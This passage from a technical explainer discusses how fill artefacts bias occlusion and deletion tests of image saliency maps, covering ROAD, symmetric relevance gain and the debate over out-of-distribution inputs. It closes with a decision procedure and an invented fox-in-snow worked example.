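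The ranking from another architecture is a useful control because a map may beat a random order simply by highlighting the object, which most networks use. If the map also beats one made for a different network, it probably contains information specific to the network under study.

### ROAD and the shape of the mask

The outline of the covered area can reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A correct map highlights the object, and the test then greys out that side. Retraining the network on the greyed pictures, as ROAR does, can teach it to answer from the position of the grey area. Its accuracy then stays high, so the correct map gets a bad score.

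To measure this leak, they trained a small ResNet on the masks alone, using masks for photographs from CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images in ten classes. With masks from one saliency method, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

Their remedy, called ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the mask hard to detect. It replaces each covered pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

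new value = 1/6 × (sum of the 4 direct neighbours) + 1/12 × (sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours)

If the direct neighbours are all 0.6 and the diagonal ones all 0.3, the new value is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. If neighbouring pixels are also covered, their values are unknown too, so the program solves the equations for all the covered pixels together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't recognise filled pixels by their smoothness.

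The tests agreed better with ROAD. Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods by covering the most important pixels first, and again by covering the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.01 with a fixed colour and 0.58 with ROAD's fill, where 1 is perfect agreement. With ROAD, the rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two orders. Rong and colleagues therefore leave out the retraining, which cuts the time to test one method from 65 minutes to about half a minute.

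The leak mainly affects retrained networks, because a network that wasn't trained on such masks has had no chance to learn what their shapes mean. A network that wasn't retrained may still recognise a covered object by its outline, as ResNet-50 did with painted-over sunglasses. The main experiments also used tiny images and maps that select scattered pixels, which are easy to fill from their neighbours. In the middle of a large covered area, ROAD's fill is a smooth blend of distant colours and may look about as unnatural as blur.

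Later work found that the pattern of the mask still affects ROAD's scores. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* reports that smoothing a saliency map usually improves its ROAD score, although smoothing can't add information about the network. Trędowicz and colleagues kept a random 10% of the pixels in each photograph and filled in the rest with ROAD's method. A vision transformer still gave the correct class an average probability of 51.6%, compared with 28.3% when they kept the top 10% according to Integrated Gradients, a common gradient-based method. The random pixels sample the picture evenly, so the fill can largely rebuild it. A random order is therefore a hard baseline to beat in this version of the test, and scoring below it doesn't prove that a map is worthless.

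Generated fills have a different weakness in such tests. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map ranks the snow first, but when the test covers the snow, an inpainter fills the gap with more snow. The probability of "husky" then hardly falls, so the correct map scores badly.

### Symmetric relevance gain

Blücher and colleagues try to reduce the influence of the fill by covering each image in both orders, once with the most important regions first and once with the least important first. The symmetric relevance gain (SRG) is the difference between the two areas:

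SRG = area with least important first − area with most important first

A random map scores zero on average, because reversing a random order gives another random order. The idea is that a fill which is harsh on every image lowers both areas, so some of its effect cancels. If *R* is the area for a random order, covering the most important regions first can beat it by at most *R*, and covering the least important first by at most 1 − *R*. The two limits add up to 1 whatever *R* is. (One formula in the 2024 study labels the good directions the wrong way round. A low area is good when the most important regions go first.)

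Inserting the most important patches first produces the same images, in reverse order, as covering the least important first, provided the covering is the same. SRG therefore equals the insertion score minus the deletion score. In the breast MRI results with attention masking, Grad-CAM's insertion score was 0.637 and its deletion score 0.336, so its SRG is 0.301. For the random order, SRG is 0.505 − 0.512 = −0.007, close to zero as it should be.

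Blücher and colleagues tested SRG with 40 occlusion strategies, combining five fills, four numbers of regions and two versions of ResNet-50. On 100 photographs, the 40 strategies gave 17 different rankings of the saliency methods when the most important regions were occluded first, and 23 when the least important were. SRG gave only seven rankings, which differed only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. They conclude that SRG separates the test from the choice of fill.

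The earlier study's conclusion was too strong. Picard and colleagues computed SRG for 12 saliency methods with 10 fills, and the ranking of the methods still changed with the fill, about as much as it did with deletion or insertion alone. They suggest that the earlier study lacked fills that remove information thoroughly.

SRG can't correct for a very harsh fill. If covering any region destroys the model's confidence, the curve for the least important regions collapses too. In the invented example, the good map's two areas might then be 0.22 and 0.20, for an SRG of 0.02. Subtraction removes an offset that both curves share, but it can't restore a difference that the fill has erased. Covering in both orders is still useful, because a map may be good at finding irrelevant regions and poor at finding the most important one, and reporting the two areas separately shows this.

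### Scoring a map with the fill that made it

An occlusion map ranks regions by how much covering them with a particular fill lowers the model's score. A deletion test with the same fill then checks whether covering those regions lowers the score. This gives the map an unfair advantage, and any artefact the fill causes counts in the map's favour.

The four-pixel image from earlier, which the model scores as 3A + B − C, shows how large the advantage can be. The black-fill map ranks the pixels A, B, D, C, and the white-fill map ranks them C, D, A, B. The table gives the sum of the model's scores after each of the four deletion steps, and a lower sum is better.

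| Map | Tested with black | Tested with white |
|---|---|---|
| Made with black | −1.3 | 12.7 |
| Made with white | 6.0 | 9.0 |

Each map outperforms the others on the test that uses its own fill. This always happens when the model's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, because covering pixels in order of their individual effects then lowers the score fastest. Picard and colleagues prove this for a fill of zero, where occlusion and RISE both give the best possible ranking.

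Their second result is for a test that adds a random amount between 0 and 1 to each pixel. They say the best method here is the plain gradient, which ranks pixels by their weights alone, but the sign appears to be wrong. Brightening a pixel with a large positive weight raises the score, so the reverse order gives the lowest area. Their broader point still holds, because the best order now depends only on the weights and no longer on the pixels' brightness.

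The advantage of using the same fill for the map and the test seems to be smaller in real networks. Blücher and colleagues made maps with four fills and tested each map with all four. They used Shapley values, which average a region's effect over many combinations of other covered regions. The map with the matching fill came first in six of eight comparisons and was less than 0.002 behind in the other two. When the test used simple inpainting, the matching map had an SRG of 0.47 and the worst mismatched one had 0.40. Both scored higher than the best method of another kind, which had 0.35, so the mismatch didn't change which kind of method scored highest in that test.

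A saliency map can score lower when the fill changes between making the map and scoring it. SEAMS, a method that Trędowicz and colleagues published in July 2026, searches for a small set of pixels that is enough to preserve a network's output. During the search, it fills the rest of the image with a mixture of heavy blur and a distorted copy of the same photograph. On ten photographs, the average class probability was 0.934 when everything outside the selected pixels was blurred, but only 0.682 when it was grey. For a photograph of a coucal, a kind of bird, the probability was 1.000 with blur and 0.261 with grey.

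Trędowicz and colleagues use the drop to measure how much the selected pixels rely on the blurred background. This is reasonable, but the grey fill may also have introduced an artefact. Neither figure measures the effect of the selected pixels alone. As they acknowledge, the pixels are sufficient only in combination with a particular fill.

To their credit, they based the main comparison on fills that SEAMS had not used. SEAMS came first when they replaced the least important pixels with the channel mean, and when they kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled the rest with ROAD's method. But when they covered the most important pixels first with ROAD's fill, SEAMS came fourth on one of the two transformers. This weakness is understandable, because a method designed to find a sufficient set of pixels can leave out others that are equally useful.

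They also scored the maps on a network that hadn't been used to make them. Pixels chosen for a vision transformer preserved a probability of 53.6% on ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional network, against 43.9% for random pixels. This rules out that SEAMS merely exploits quirks of one network, but it doesn't show that the map is faithful to the vision transformer, because pixels that show the object clearly will help almost any classifier.

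The evaluation becomes fully circular when a method is trained on the test used to score it. *Learn to Rank* (2026) optimises its maps directly for deletion and insertion scores. Good results on those tests then show that the training worked, but checking whether the maps are better in any other sense requires a different test with a different fill.

One way to treat all maps equally is to score them with a fill that none of them used. Picard and colleagues construct such a fill for each network by optimising an image until the features entering the last layer are close to zero. This fill removed information while shifting inputs less out of distribution than the standard fills they compared. But a piece of it pasted into a photograph still has a border.

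### What to report with a score

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, and argue that the choice of test needs justification. Suppose a photograph contains two dogs and a map highlights only one. Keeping just that dog preserves the prediction, so the map correctly passes a test of whether the region is sufficient for the prediction. Covering that dog barely changes the prediction, because the other dog remains, so the map also correctly fails a test of whether the prediction depends on the region.

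A reader can judge a score if the report includes the following:

1. What the map is supposed to show, and why the test suits that purpose.
2. The fill's value in each channel, whether the software applied it before or after normalisation, and whether it lies within the range of the data.
3. The fill that made each map, if any, and at least one test with a fill that made none of them.
4. The order of covering, the size of the regions and of the steps, and whether a high or a low score is good.
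5. The output that the test tracks, such as the probability or logit of the predicted class or of the correct one.
6. The score of a random order under every fill, and of a compact control such as a map from another image.
7. The full curves in both orders, including the values for the uncovered and the completely covered image.
8. The number of images and a confidence interval for the difference between two maps on the same images.

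## Deciding whether an artefact undermines the conclusion

Almost every painted patch has some effect of its own on the score, so a fill artefact alone does not make a map useless. Whether it matters depends on how the map is used. People use occlusion maps to rank regions, to compare how much regions matter, and to claim that a network relies on something or ignores it. An artefact that leaves the ranking intact can still invalidate a claim that the network relies on a region.

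### Constant and position-dependent artefacts

Suppose that covering three regions of a photograph removes evidence worth 2.0, 0.3 and 0.1 logits, and that the effect of the fill adds to these amounts.

| Region | True effect | With a constant artefact of 1.5 | Varying artefact | With the varying artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lawn | 0.3 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
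| Fence | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The constant artefact doesn't change the order of the regions. The varying one puts the lawn first, although it averages only 1.03 logits. For a ranking, the artefact's variation across the image matters more than its magnitude.

If *t* is a region's true effect, *a* its artefact and *m* the measured value, the difference between two regions is:

*m*<sub>1</sub> − *m*<sub>2</sub> = (*t*<sub>1</sub> − *t*<sub>2</sub>) + (*a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub>)

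An artefact that is the same size in every region cancels out when regions are compared. If the artefacts vary, let *R* be the largest artefact minus the smallest. Any two regions whose measured values differ by more than *R* must be in the right order. In the example, *R* is 2.5 − 0.2 = 2.3, so the lawn's lead of 0.4 over the head could come from the artefacts alone. Real effects don't add this neatly, so the rule gives only a rough idea of how large a lead has to be.

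Artefacts undermine comparisons of size more easily. The head's true effect is 6.7 times the lawn's, but the constant artefact reduces the ratio to 1.9. The difference stays at 1.7 logits, so differences are safer to report than ratios or percentages. Many programs rescale a heat map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest 1. This removes a constant artefact exactly, but it also removes the true zero, and even a map that consists entirely of artefacts would have a bright spot.

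Effect sizes from maps made with different patch sizes aren't comparable, even if the fill is perfect. Ancona and colleagues point out that the result depends strongly on the number of input values replaced at once. In the radar study by Schlegel and Hänsch, for example, the largest patch covered 1/16 of the image and the smallest 1/4,096.

A claim that the network relies on a region assumes that a value of zero means covering the region has no effect, so even a constant artefact can undermine the claim. In the example, covering the fence has almost no true effect, but its measured value of 1.6 makes it look important. An artefact can also hide a region that matters. If a grey patch over the obelisk removes 2.0 logits of evidence for it but adds 1.9, the map shows only 0.1.

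Claims that a network relies on a particular feature are hard to check because nobody knows exactly what a network trained on ordinary photographs uses. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by adding a known feature themselves. They randomly reassigned the labels of bird photographs, so that the birds no longer predicted the label, and then altered the photographs with one of the two labels, for example by adding a watermark. A network that still labels new photographs correctly must be using the alteration.

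They trained 100 networks in this way, and 70% of them reached an accuracy above 95%. Nearly all the importance in a map of these networks should fall inside the area that the alteration could affect. None of the five methods tested, which included LIME, achieved this consistently. SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, did best. When the area made up 40% of the image, SHAP placed an average of 69% of the importance inside it, compared with 40% for a random map. The experiment doesn't show how much of the error came from fills, but it is a good reason not to treat a bright region as proof that the network relies on that region.

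A network may still use a region whose value is near zero, because another region may contain the same evidence, as with the small boxes in the watermark example.

### Conditions that change the risk

| Condition | Effect on the risk | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Strong contrast between fill and surroundings | Raises it, by different amounts at different positions | Inferred from how filters work |
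| Fill that resembles a class | Raises it | Measured |
| Long border | Raises it | Measured for patch size with many patches at once; the border's role is inferred |
| Narrow range of colours in the training images | Probably raises it | Inferred |
| Small margin between the top two classes | Raises it for probabilities and predicted labels | Inferred from the softmax formula |
| Training that included covered images | Lowers it | Measured |

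Contrast is the condition most likely to distort a ranking because it changes as the patch moves. In the earlier arithmetic, a mean-grey patch differed in brightness from snow by 7.3 units and from ground of average colour by none. If each unit of difference lowered the logit by 0.2 (an invented rate), every patch on the snow would gain about 1.5 logits of false importance, while patches on the ground would gain none. Nobody seems to have plotted importance against contrast in a real network, so the actual rate is unknown.

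A fill that resembles a class also distorts conclusions about the rest of the picture. When Balasubramanian and Feizi blacked out prairie grouse, the network classified them as "black grouse". The bird's surroundings may contain useful evidence that the black shape outweighs, so someone may wrongly conclude from the error that the network makes little use of them.

A square patch of fixed size has the same length of border almost everywhere, so the border's contribution should vary less than the contrast's. The main exception is at the edge of the image. For example, a 45-pixel patch in a corner has only two sides inside the photograph, so it has 90 pixels of border instead of 180. Superpixels differ in outline, so those with long, ragged borders may rank higher for that reason alone.

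Training on images with few colours does not constrain how a network responds to magenta, so its response to a magenta patch could be almost anything. This is plausible but untested. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* notes that medical images vary less than ImageNet photographs and that nobody knows how missingness bias depends on this variety.

The margin matters because softmax makes probabilities most sensitive to logit changes when two classes are nearly tied. If two classes have equal logits, an artefact that lowers the first class's logit by 0.5 lowers its probability from 50% to 38%. If the first class leads by 4 logits, the same artefact lowers its probability only from 98.2% to 97.1%. An artefact of 1.5 logits also changes the predicted label if the margin is 1, but not if it is 4. Mapping logits instead of probabilities or predicted labels avoids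 both problems.

Training on inputs with parts removed also helps with text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, trained text classifiers on an extra copy of each example with many of its words removed. This reduced the accuracy lost to missing words by up to 22.9 percentage points and lowered accuracy on complete texts by only 0.7 points on average. It also nearly eliminated the differences between methods of removing words, which suggests that the choice of replacement mattered less after this training.

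Most of the measurements in the table come from heavily covered images, so they may overstate the risk from a single small patch.

### Is an out-of-distribution response an error?

If a grey patch on the lawn lowers the "Labrador" logit by 2.8, the network really does respond that way to the patched picture. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should include such responses. Much of the argument concerns Shapley values for tabular data, but it also applies to occlusion maps.

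*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) treats a model's inputs as the causes of its output. To find an input's effect, one changes its value and holds the other inputs fixed. The resulting combination of inputs need not be one that could occur in the world, because the question is how the model responds to its inputs.

Their best argument uses a program with two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. In the data the two are always equal, and each value occurs half the time. The program returns the first input. Suppose both are 1. Before anyone knows either input, the expected output is 0.5. Learning that the second input is 1 raises the expectation to 1, because the first must then be 1 as well. If the first input is already known, learning the second adds nothing. A Shapley value averages the two cases, so the second input gets an importance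 of (0.5 + 0)/2 = 0.25, although the program never uses it.

If we instead set the second input to 1 and draw the first from its usual values, the expected output stays at 0.5, and the second input correctly gets zero importance. The same problem could arise with the cat-or-dog classifier that relied on a watermark. A method that fills covered areas with whatever usually appears alongside a cat's ears would put the watermark back, and might then assign importance to the ears.

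This argument supports intervening on inputs, but it doesn't make a grey patch neutral. Janzing and colleagues draw replacement values from the data rather than using one fixed colour. They also say that asking about an input's influence makes sense only after specifying what the input should have been instead. Even on their view, the statement "the lawn is worth 2.8 logits" is incomplete without "compared with a grey square".

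Hase and colleagues accept part of this. They say that for a single trained model, a drop in confidence is unambiguous because the replacement caused it. But they object that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from its data, and on inputs unlike any in training, the output also depends on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

One example is a model that judges whether single words are positive or negative. To explain its judgement of "good", an occlusion method replaces the word with a mask symbol that never appeared in training. Suppose two copies of the model, trained from different random starts, both give "good" a 95% chance of being positive. If the first gives the mask symbol 50% and the second gives it 90%, the word's importance is 0.45 in the first and 0.05 in the second. Both copies learned the same thing about the word, so the difference comes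 entirely from their untrained responses to the mask symbol.

In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues argue that explanations should use only realistic inputs. They trained a network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. When the explanation mixed values from different people, sex had no importance in the second version. When it used realistic combinations of values, the explanations of the two versions were similar. The second version could still infer a person's sex from other details, so the explanation based on mixed values might wrongly reassure someone checking for discrimination.

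Frye and colleagues also generated data in which they knew why certain points were unusual. Each point had 20 values, and in the unusual points the first five disagreed with the rest. A detector found all of these points. They counted an explanation as wrong unless it ranked those five values highest. With unrealistic mixtures, a quarter of the explanations were wrong when the data had little noise, and two thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Realistic inputs produced far fewer errors.

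Someone who agrees with Janzing and colleagues could reply that this test takes the right answer from how the data were made, not from what the detector computes. Using realistic inputs can also assign importance to a feature the model never receives. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without giving it people's body mass index. The realistic method still assigned the index some importance, because the index was correlated with inputs the model did use. This would mislead anyone trying to repair the model.

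The clearest experiments in favour of intervention use linear models. In a test with loan applications, Chen and colleagues set each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they chose the features by intervention. But a linear model applies the same weights to inputs unlike its training data, while a convolutional network's response to a grey square may have little to do with what it learned from photographs. This is a good reason to take the objections of Hase, Frye and their colleagues seriously for images.

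Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between intervention and realistic inputs depends on the purpose. Intervention suits a bank's customer who wants to know what to change, while realistic inputs suit a biologist who wants to know which genes affect a disease. Sarpong and Commey make a similar distinction between debugging a model and measuring how well a feature predicts. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) tries to combine the two approaches in a single framework.

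A network's response to out-of-distribution occlusion matters in itself when something may cover part of the image in use. For example, a delivery robot's camera may get mud on its lens. If none of the training images had mud on them, a muddy image is out-of-distribution but realistic. If the network then mistakes a pavement for a maze, that fault needs fixing, and filling the muddy area with plausible pavement would hide it. The test should use real mud or a close imitation, because the response to a neat grey square may be quite different. Even then, the drop in score measures the network's robustness to mud rather than its reliance on the pavement underneath.

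The grey patch therefore does change the network's Labrador score, but it is a mistake to report that change as the effect of hiding the lawn.

### A decision procedure

The steps below follow from the arithmetic and experiments above, but nobody seems to have tested them together.

1. Write the claim in one sentence and decide whether it concerns order, size, reliance or the lack of it.
2. Decide what the claim compares the photograph with. If it is about real covers such as mud or stickers, test those covers and report the response as it is. If it is about the hidden content, continue.
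3. Make the map in logits and use the table of conditions to find where the artefact is likely to be largest.
4. Repeat the map with other opaque fills, including a strong colour. Under each fill, also measure control areas that should not matter, with at least one on each kind of background. The spread of the control values gives a rough estimate of *R*.
5. Apply the test for the claim:

| Claim | It stands if |
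|---|---|
| A matters more than B | A leads under every fill, by more than the spread of the controls on their two backgrounds |
| A matters more than B by a certain amount | The difference is similar under every fill; a ratio also needs controls close to zero |
| The network relies on A | A's lowest value is well above the highest control value on a similar background |
| The network ignores A | A stays close to the controls under every fill, even when one also covers other regions that may contain the same evidence |

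6. If the fills disagree or share a weakness, use a repair that keeps the covered pixels out of the network and measure again. If this isn't possible, narrow the claim or drop it.

### A fox in the snow

Suppose a wildlife project uses a ResNet-50 to sort photographs from automatic cameras. Most of the model's training images show winter scenes, and none have any part covered. In one photograph, a fox stands in the snow near a tree stump. The camera has printed its name in a dark bar at the bottom and again in a top corner. The model's logits are 8.0 for "fox" and 6.5 for "dog".

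The project makes an occlusion map with a 45-pixel mean-grey patch. The snow bank has an importance of 2.9, the fox's head 2.6, its tail 0.9 and the printed name at the bottom 0.4. The team draws four conclusions: the snow bank matters more than the head, the network relies on the head, the head matters about three times as much as the tail, and the network ignores the name.

All four claims are about what the patch hides, since nobody expects grey squares in front of the cameras. The conditions suggest that a large artefact is most likely over the snow, because grey contrasts strongly with it. The margin of 1.5 is also small. Covering the snow bank lowers "fox" to 5.1, so the label changes to "dog" if the dog's logit stays the same. A list of changed labels would therefore have made the snow look decisive.

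The team repeats the measurements with three other fills and adds two control areas, the stump and some empty snow far from the fox. It has access to the network's layers, so it also tries layer masking. These are the (invented) results:

| Region | Grey | Black | White | Magenta | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow bank | 2.9 | 4.1 | 0.3 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Fox's head | 2.6 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
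| Fox's tail | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Name at the bottom | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Stump (control) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Empty snow (control) | 2.7 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.2 |

The claim that the snow bank matters more than the head fails. With a grey fill, the snow bank leads the head by 0.3, while the two controls differ by 2.4. The snow bank's low value with a white fill doesn't settle the matter, because a white patch still looks like snow. Layer masking provides much better evidence, giving 0.4 for the snow bank and 2.4 for the head. But the network may still use snow as a clue to foxes, since each patch covers only a little of the snow and leaves plenty visible. The map can't be used to tell whether it does, and photographs of foxes on grass would be a better test.

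The claim that the network relies on the head still holds. The head's lowest value is 2.4, and the stump, which has similar brightness and texture, never exceeds 0.5.

The head also matters more than the tail, by 1.6 or 1.7 logits in every column. The claim that it matters "three times as much" is less secure, because subtracting the stump's value from both gives a ratio of 2.3/0.6 = 3.8 with grey but 2.0/0.3 = 6.7 with white. The team should report the difference and leave out the ratio.

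The claim that the network ignores the printed name is false. The name's values are almost the same as the stump's because the camera printed the name twice, only one copy was covered at a time, and either copy is enough for the network. When the team covers both with grey, the logit falls by 2.2, compared with 0.6 for two grey patches on dark, empty parts of the picture. With layer masking, it falls by 1.9. The project should crop both copies out of its photographs before training the network again.
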